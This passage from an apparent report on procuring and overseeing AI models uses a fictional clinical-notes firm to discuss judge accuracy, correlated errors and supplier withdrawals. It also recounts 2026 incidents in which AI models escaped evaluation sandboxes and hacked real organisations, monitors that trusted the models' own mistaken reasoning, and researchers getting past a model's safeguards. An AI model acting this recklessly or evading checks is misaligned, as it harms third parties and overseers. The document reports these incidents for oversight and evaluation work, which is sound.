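In the labelled sample, q is 6.5%, and the formula correctly gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%. If the judge flags 8% of notes the following month, the estimated fault rate doubles to 4%, though a manager who saw only the rise from 6.5% to 8% on a dashboard might not worry.

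The estimate is sensitive to f. If the judge flags 6% of good notes rather than 5%, the second month's fault rate comes out at 2.7%, so a small change in the judge could explain most of the apparent rise. Larkfield should have clinicians label a fresh sample whenever it starts selling to a different type of clinic or the seller updates the judge. It should also record how often the two clinicians initially disagreed. If they often disagreed about what counts as a reversed finding, the judge's score depends partly on whose view was adopted.

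### When two checks miss the same faults

A judge that misses a fifth of the faults is not very reassuring, so Larkfield might look for a better one and add a second judge behind it. How much the second judge helps depends on whether the two miss the same notes. Suppose each misses a share p of faulty notes, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The share that both miss is:

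p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each judge misses 10% of faulty notes and the misses are unrelated, both miss 1%. If r is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faulty notes, 55 would get past both judges instead of 10. The second judge would catch only 45% of the faulty notes the first one missed, even though it catches 90% overall.

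Several studies suggest that language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly, using two public collections of test results, and on their errors in rating CVs. As might be expected, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of such questions in one collection. But Google's text-unicorn and an early Palmyra model, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions.

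More accurate models had more similar errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. This is a problem for buyers, who want an accurate judge for an accurate model. Shared characteristics also made errors more similar, but all the features in the analysis together explained only 34% to 62% of the variation, depending on the dataset. A judge from a different supplier is probably better than one closely related to the model it scores, but it could still make many of the same mistakes.

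*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked at random among the nine wrong answers, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models on average. But all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. Some of these questions may have mistakes in the answer key, which is a good reason to check a bought test suite by hand.

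These agreement rates describe how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r describes how often they are wrong together. The rates still matter for a judge, because a judge that would choose the same wrong answer as the model will probably mark it correct. Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that judge models tend to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. None of this research used clinical notes, so Larkfield has to measure the overlap itself by running both judges on its labelled faulty notes and counting the ones that both miss.

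A team that already uses one judge may do better to add a cruder check that fails for different reasons than to add a second, similar judge. If two similar judges each miss 10% of reversed findings and their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, both will miss 5.5%. A simple rule that misses 20% is worse than either judge alone, but if its misses are unrelated to the first judge's, the rule and that judge will both miss only 2%.

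### The tests that reached real companies

In 2026 several AI laboratories learned that a hosted test environment can differ from what its buyer expects. Irregular, an Israeli security company, builds simulated networks in which laboratories test whether their unreleased models can hack. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had got into real organisations' systems during tests that Irregular ran.

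The environments belonged to Irregular and had live internet access when they should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company's own prompt told the model it had no internet access. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew about the misconfiguration. OpenAI (2026) also describes a misconfigured environment and a model that had been told it was offline. Meta attributed the misconfiguration in its case to the independent tester, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, which relays a BBC report.

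Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that someone unintentionally made internet access available. It also focuses on a second mistake, in which staff invented a company name for an exercise and their background check missed a little-known real website with the same name. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported in November.

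Nobody seems to have been watching closely enough to stop the runs. Anthropic says that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand, monitored the logs in real time and read more transcripts. Irregular replies, in effect, that monitoring is hard when the model is supposed to attack something, because ordinary security software flags nearly everything the model does. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

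Anthropic's July review found six such runs among 141,006, so a reviewer who read 3,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 12% chance of seeing one. But the rarity of the attacks hardly excuses missing the open connection. One attempt to reach an outside address before each run would probably have revealed it.

Anthropic noticed the incidents first, at least according to the dates the companies have given. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had found three incidents by the next day, and it told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

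Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), it notified all four laboratories in late July, but they disclosed their cases separately, and Google was the last to do so. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the firm would not say whether other clients were affected.

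Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish its account until all relevant customers had commented publicly. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that only three laboratories had come forward by then, and that security experts complained that the firm did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular says that everything disclosed came from one underlying issue in a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its incidents. The two accounts do not quite match, although the same configuration fault could have affected several scenarios.

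A testing firm with several customers can discover a fault through one of them and warn the others, as Irregular apparently did. But the firm owes each customer confidentiality, so outsiders may wait weeks to hear about the fault. If Larkfield rents a test environment, the incident clause in its contract should cover faults that other customers find.

### What the later investigation changed

Anthropic's July search relied partly on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

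Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued the task recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not indicated anything so severe.

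Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. It relied on the model's reasoning as evidence, so it accepted the model's mistaken claim that the environment was simulated and concluded that no real harm was occurring. Larkfield could cause the same problem by showing its judge the model's explanation of a note, so it should show the judge the transcript and the note instead.

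The UK's AI Security Institute had a different kind of incident at about the same time. It had deliberately given models internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two involving an OpenAI model. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Its controls did not depend on anyone rereading old transcripts, but with only one case of each kind, it is hard to say how much better they were.

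### What happened to outside testing

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. Reuters (2026) reported that external tests of unreleased models were paused for "several weeks" and internal ones only briefly. The external tests resumed at the end of August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out the changes. Outside testers must now meet requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

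OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, who may switch on internet access or lower safeguards, and when a test must stop. Irregular says it will write down each exercise's setup and assumptions with the customer, recheck invented names before every run, and have people read more of the logs.

Nobody has settled whether such tests should have internet access. Lahav and the AI Security Institute argue that controlled access may be the best way to measure what some models can do, since real attackers use the internet. A sealed environment is safer but may make a model look less capable than it is. Larkfield makes a milder version of the same tradeoff when it tests on invented patients instead of real records.

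### What outsiders see and what they depend on

The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic had to gather transcripts for METR, which had not yet examined anything. Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company's own assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

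Evaluators need the laboratory's permission to do this work, and often its money. The laboratories choose who reviews them, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Irregular is a commercial firm whose customers are the companies it tests. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But it accepts model access and tokens (free use of the models) from the companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, but METR would find it hard to work without the access and tokens.

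Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a body, like the one that oversees company auditors in the US, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

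Time can limit an outside assessment as much as money. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days at the company and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' outputs were often wrong or overconfident. An evaluator can be financially independent and still rely on models that share the errors it is looking for.

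Suppliers also have some reason to worry about theft through outsiders. In May 2026, hackers systematically probed METR's computer systems, and METR (2026) thinks they may have wanted access to the laboratories' most advanced models.

### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of its own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

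Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of three tiers, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

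Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR's next reports included *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers had worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company removed nothing. They had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was probably less to remove.

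METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

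Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too. He also said the assessment began before the September pledge and was separate from it, so it is not yet evidence of how embedding works. METR's investigation of the testing incidents may provide better evidence. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information.

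METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are very useful to a customer such as Larkfield, which will never see the evidence itself. Without them, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator found little or wasn't allowed to report more of what it found.

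OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.
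- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI describes the access as deep, and it can include source code, training data and unreleased models. But it may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also approves in advance which employees Apollo and Transluce may speak to. OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. (Mother Jones, which reported these limits, discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.)

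NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out to NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. On the published terms he is right, since the assessors have to ask to speak to other employees, while few employees need permission to talk to a colleague about their work.

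## When a supplier restricts, changes or withdraws a model

The supplier decides how long the model stays on sale, who may use it and for what, however well Larkfield tests and monitors it.

Retirement is the most predictable of these decisions. An old model occupies servers that could run a newer one, so the supplier eventually sets a date after which the endpoint returns errors. Version pinning doesn't help, because the pinned name stops working too. Retirement also makes old faults harder to investigate. If the supplier retires a model in January and a patient complains in March about a note from November, Larkfield can't run that consultation through the model again. Larkfield should keep complete inputs and outputs and rerun any disputed case while the endpoint still works.

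A dispute over a model's usage terms can affect organisations that have no part in it. In February 2026, Anthropic declined to give the US government a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the label barred both the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

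Suppliers also limit what a model will do and who gets the strongest version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity could use it at launch. Everyone else got Fable 5, which blocked some questions about cybersecurity and biology and gave deliberately degraded answers about how to build powerful AI models. Testers can see when a model refuses, but they could easily mistake a deliberately poor answer for the best it can do.

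### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models were unaffected. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any access by foreign nationals and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

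Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that all customers lost access because the company had no reliable way to check in real time which of them were foreign. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had about an hour and a half to comply.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In his letter, Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both descriptions could be accurate if the letter named the danger without giving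 evidence for it.

The two sides also disagree about what led to the controls. A senior White House official told Politico they were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic says its own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

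The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's law-firm note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had previously advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Even a customer who had studied the export rules carefully would have had little reason to expect the suspension. One Fable 5 customer, with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

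On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 full days offline. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

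### What users did in the meantime

In a notice reproduced in AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), Anthropic told developers that new sessions in its own products would run on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable 5 sessions already in progress would end in an error, as would any request to Fable 5 from a customer's software. Someone using Anthropic's chatbot could therefore continue with a different model, but a product that called Fable 5 stopped working unless its developers had built in an alternative.

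Some of the disrupted work was safety work. Suvrankar Datta, who leads a research group on AI in healthcare at Ashoka University in India, was about to test Fable 5 on his team's medical benchmarks. "Everything stopped. Our entire plan changed," he says in Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*. The team went back to Opus 4.8, which it had already evaluated. In Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, the head of an Indian security company says that firms had to return to older testing tools and manual code review, and that repairs would again take weeks instead of hours. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*.

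These accounts come from people with a stake in access, and they include no measurements of the harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so its suspension probably disrupted mostly customers' plans. If the government had suspended a model that products had relied on for a year, the disruption would have been much worse.

The system that returned on 1 July was also different. Anthropic had added a classifier, a small model that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that it was also refusing basic biology questions.

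A team that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days could not assume its results still applied in July, because some answers would now come from another model. The team would need to log which model gave each answer and count each model's errors separately.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor, a popular coding tool, offers models from several suppliers. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it was not confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It says that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

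OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor because the contract allowed this for a limited period after a change of ownership. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but said that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. The developers who used Cursor had done nothing wrong and could not have prevented the sale.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, and added newer ones. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers can use the models and their outputs, but the companies have published few details.

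Teams that moved their work to another model by the deadline acted sensibly, even though the move turned out to be unnecessary. On the planned shutoff date, nobody outside the negotiations knew how long the extension would last, so teams that did nothing were lucky, and waiting for certainty would have been a poor strategy.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 probably didn't interrupt services that customers were already using, since the Associated Press reported it as a pause in training. OpenAI's own wording leaves some doubt, because the company said it was pausing training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a model that can operate other software) for its most capable models.

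### What a new model does to old evidence

Suppose Larkfield's supplier suspends its model on a Friday evening. An engineer can connect another supplier's model within an hour, and it will accept the same text and return something that looks like a clinical note. Replacing the test evidence takes much longer. The table uses invented figures and assumes that a clinician needs five minutes to check a note and works 7.5 hours a day.

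| Evidence Larkfield holds | Test cases | After a change of model | Staff days to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the transcripts | 500 | Still holds | 0 |
| Retrieval, permissions and the name filter | 200 | Mostly holds; needs a quick rerun | 1 |
| Choice of instructions | 400 | Void, because the new model may need different wording | 8 |
| Clinicians' check of saved notes | 3,000 | Void | 33 |
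| Judge model's accuracy, from a second reading of 1,000 of those notes | Counted above | Void, because the new model may make errors that the judge misses | 11 |
| Hostile instructions and needless refusals | 300 | Void | 3 |
| Side-by-side trial at one clinic | None | Void | 4 |

The change invalidates 3,700 of the 4,400 test cases, or 84%, and replacing the evidence takes 60 staff days. If three people could divide the work evenly, they would need four weeks. If they had started on the Monday after the Fable 5 order, they would have finished on 10 July, nine days after the original model came back. They would then have had to retest the original because it had a new classifier.

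By contrast, OpenAI's notice to Cursor left 54 working days before the planned shutoff, enough for the same team to do all of this and deal with some surprises.

### Whether to switch or stop

Larkfield can't wait four weeks to decide what its clinics should do on Monday morning. It can switch off the assistant or connect a model it hasn't validated.

Stopping also has drawbacks. If the clinics produce 20,000 notes a day and each takes four minutes longer to write by hand, their doctors together lose about 1,330 hours a day. Some will see fewer patients, and tired doctors also leave allergies out of notes they write themselves.

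Switching could be worse. Suppose the old model made serious errors in 2% of drafts and the new one makes them in 6%. Doctors would receive 800 more faulty drafts a day, and if they caught nine in ten, 80 more errors would enter patients' records daily. The new model might also be better, but Larkfield doesn't know, and its customers would be relying on tests done with the old model.

A small test over the weekend would rule out the worst possibilities. Two clinicians could read 300 of the new model's notes in about 12 and a half hours each. If the rate of serious errors had risen from 2% to 6%, they would expect to find about 18 instead of six, a difference that would be hard to miss. They could still miss an increase in a rare fault. If reversed findings rose from one note in a thousand to five, there would be a 22% chance of seeing none in 300 notes.

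For this product, the best choice is probably to stop the assistant on Friday, run the weekend test, and then restart one clinic at a time with a warning on every draft. Doctors know how to write notes without the assistant, so stopping it for a few days is fairly safe.

The decision is different when the missing model was itself a safeguard. If the supplier withdraws the judge that looks for reversed findings, switching off the check leaves more errors undetected. An untested replacement is better than none, provided it can only add warnings. Larkfield should not let it clear notes that a doctor would otherwise have read.

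### Preparing a fallback

Larkfield would have had better choices that Friday if it had prepared one of the following.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier, validated in advance | The 60 staff days, plus retesting whenever either model or the instructions change | Both suppliers may depend on the same cloud company or answer to the same government |
| An open-weight model | The same validation, plus servers and people to run them | The notes may be worse, and Larkfield has to monitor and repair the system itself |
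| A mode without AI | Doctors' time, and regular practice | It may be too slow once clinics have planned their staffing around the assistant |
| A model of Larkfield's own | Millions of euros and a specialist team | It would probably be less capable, and Larkfield would still need chips, data and a host |

A second supplier is the obvious choice, but it doesn't help when both suppliers are offline at once. Suppose each is offline for ten hours a year, including four hours caused by failures at a cloud company they both use. Even if their other outages never overlap, switching between them avoids only six of the ten hours. Larkfield should ask both suppliers where they run their models. It should also check that its own software, backups and login system don't all depend on the same cloud.

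Buying one model through several clouds protects against a cloud failure, but Fable 5 was unavailable through all three big clouds because the order concerned the model itself. A second American supplier would not be complete protection either. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Mayer Brown notes that in the same month as the Fable 5 order, another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A supplier in another country would reduce Larkfield's exposure to the US government but add exposure to a different one.

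An open-weight model is the only ready-made model that a supplier can't switch off, as long as Larkfield has already downloaded it and runs it on machines it controls. If Larkfield rents those machines from the cloud company that hosts its main model, one failure could still stop both. The fallback could be a smaller model that only arranges the transcript under headings. It would need fewer tests than one that writes complete notes, and doctors would still have less to type than if they had no model.

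The mode without AI is worth having whatever else Larkfield buys, because it is the only one that works when every model is unavailable. In this mode, the review screen could show the transcript, the medication list and an empty template. Larkfield should have each clinic practise using it for a morning every few months. An untested manual procedure can fail as badly as an untested model, for example if the template loads only after the assistant has produced a draft.

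Building a model makes little sense for a company of Larkfield's size. Training the 70-billion-weight model used earlier as an example on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour to rent, one training run costs almost €9 million, excluding staff and data. That is about 290 times what Larkfield paid its supplier last year. The calculation is different for a government. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the June suspension raised the question of technological sovereignty, and pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

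For Larkfield, the manual mode and one validated alternative are probably enough. It should write the exit plan in advance and name the person who may switch models, including outside working hours. The plan should include instructions adapted to the second model, the test results required for a restart, and a message to the clinics. It should also list what Larkfield will test before returning to the old model, because switching back is also a change of model.

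### Why a supplier should be able to withdraw a model

Withdrawing a model can also protect people, although all these preparations are meant to guard against it. If researchers discovered that a hosted model would help almost anyone attack a hospital's computers, its supplier could stop every customer from using it within hours. Anthropic cut off access worldwide on the evening it received the order. A supplier that had released the weights could only ask people to delete their copies.

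A temporary withdrawal can also give defenders time. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the government wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic opposed this order but said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

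The power is less useful when other models can do the same thing. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got the same demonstration from a weaker model that stayed on sale, and the suspension mostly affected legitimate users. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Kessler did not give the committee the details of the government's assessment, so outsiders can't check one against the other.

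Larkfield should still want its supplier to have this power, since its patients are also at risk if a dangerous model stays online. Suppliers and governments could make suspensions less disruptive by letting people who test or defend systems keep their access. The government did something like this for Mythos 5, but only after two weeks, and only for organisations in the United States. Datta's team in India, which wanted to find out whether Fable 5 was safe to use in medicine, had to wait until everyone got access back.

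## Keeping enough expertise to judge what is bought

Larkfield has never trained a model and probably never will, but it needs people who can judge what its supplier delivers. When a supplier withdraws a model on a Friday, somebody at Larkfield has to decide by Monday whether another one is good enough. Larkfield doesn't need people who can prepare trillions of tokens of text or keep thousands of chips running, because the supplier employs them.

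### From building models to judging them

Someone has to write requirements that a product can fail, such as "every allergy that the patient mentions appears in the allergy field". Writing them takes more knowledge of medicine than of machine learning. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a paper on training engineers to work with AI agents, recommends teaching specification explicitly, because novices tend to omit requirements rather than word them badly. It also recommends teaching the fundamentals, because engineers can't meaningfully supervise work they don't understand.

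The team needs to know enough statistics to question an impressive number. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of a Latin American government's system for finding children at risk. The system predicted which children would enter a protection programme that separates them from their families. Its reported score was 0.94, meaning that given one child who was separated and one who wasn't, the model would rank the separated child higher 94% of the time.

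But only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated. Alerts went to the 5% of children with the highest scores, a group that included 73% of those who were separated. Among 100,000 children, that makes 5,000 alerts, about 219 of them for children who were separated, while another 81 separated children would get no alert. A caseworker who had heard that the model was "94% accurate" would misjudge the chance of separation both for children with an alert and for those without one.

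Reading a supplier's documents critically takes similar skills and a lot of time. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, which Larkfield could never spare for each new model. Larkfield's staff can still compare their own product with what the supplier tested, and ask how long the supplier expects each result to hold.

Negotiation also requires technical knowledge. A manager who asks a supplier for "more transparency" will probably get marketing material. An engineer who knows how to detect a changed model can ask for token probabilities, a dated model name and two weeks' notice of changes, all of which a supplier could provide without revealing the weights. When something goes wrong, Larkfield needs someone who can save the evidence, decide whether to stop the product, and describe the fault well enough for the supplier to reproduce it.

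### The intelligent customer rule

Nuclear safety regulators have long required this kind of expertise. In the UK, an organisation licensed by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to run a nuclear site may hire contractors for safety-related work, but it stays responsible for it. In its guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), ONR therefore expects every licensee to be an "intelligent customer". The licensee must know when it needs outside work, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise the contractor, and review the result before accepting it.

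When a contractor prepares a safety case, the licensee has to check the contractor's qualifications, method and data, understand the limits of the analysis, and challenge it. The licensee should also be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. ONR says the licensee doesn't need enough expertise to do the detailed analysis itself.

The guide lists what an inspector can ask a licensee to demonstrate, so other buyers can use it as a competence framework. The right-hand column below lists suggested equivalents for Larkfield.

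| What a nuclear licensee should be able to show | What Larkfield could show |
|---|---|
| How it judges when it needs outside expertise | A list of questions its staff can't answer, such as how to test for hostile instructions hidden in letters |
| How it derived the specification | Its reasons for allowing no more than one reversed finding in a thousand notes |
| How it assessed the technical quality of bids | The results of running the same consultations through each model it considered |
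| How it monitored the work, and why that was adequate | Its change tests and counts of doctors' corrections, with the smallest change they would detect |
| How it evaluated the product before accepting it | The clinicians' check of saved notes, and the name of the person who accepted the model |
| That it can present the safety case itself | A member of its own staff, not the supplier's, answering a clinic's questions |

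ONR prefers licensees to employ their core experts directly, but it also accepts contractors who work inside the licensee's organisation, under the licensee's rules and training. On a new power station, much of the design knowledge may start with the designer, and ONR expects the licensee to build its own expertise during the project. The designer remains an outside resource however long the relationship lasts. By that standard, Larkfield could count a statistician who works there two days a week as part of its core expertise, but not a helpful engineer at the supplier.

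Licensees also have to plan for losing staff. They should identify roles that only one person can fill, arrange cover, and formally hand over the role when that person leaves. At Larkfield, the clinical safety lead wrote the product's instructions and may be the only person who knows why each sentence is there. If that person resigned, Larkfield could still run its regression tests, but might have nobody who could judge whether a failed test mattered.

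ONR reserves the intelligent customer role for the licensee in its separate guidance on supply chains. Contractors need competent staff too, but they can't take on the licensee's job of judging their work.

### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

A nuclear licensee can usually inspect what it buys. If a pump matters to safety, the licensee can send someone to the factory. ONR expects it to oversee contractors and their subcontractors both on and off the site, and the licence conditions require it to obtain the relevant records from them. Larkfield can't watch its supplier train a model, and as a small customer on standard terms it can't insist on seeing the records.

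The pump's manufacturer also works to the licensee's specification, whereas Larkfield's supplier built a general model before it had any contact with Larkfield. Larkfield can use its specification to choose a model and design the product around it, but the supplier has no duty to meet that specification. The supplier may also change the model after Larkfield has accepted it, which would be unusual with a pump.

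A model would be harder to judge than a pump even if the buyer had full access to it. Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a pipe will burst, but nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights how often it will drop the word "no" from a consultation, so a buyer has to rely more on samples.

A nuclear regulator can make a licensee keep its experts. Most software companies have no such regulator, and the harm from dismissing a good tester may not show up for years. Larkfield can adopt the rule voluntarily, but it can't supervise the supplier in the way ONR intends. It will have to apply the rule mainly to its own product and to the decision to accept or reject a model.

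### How NASA weakened its own oversight

ONR says decisions about contractors directly contributed to several industrial accidents, including the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010. NASA is a particularly well documented example of a customer that became less able to check its contractors.

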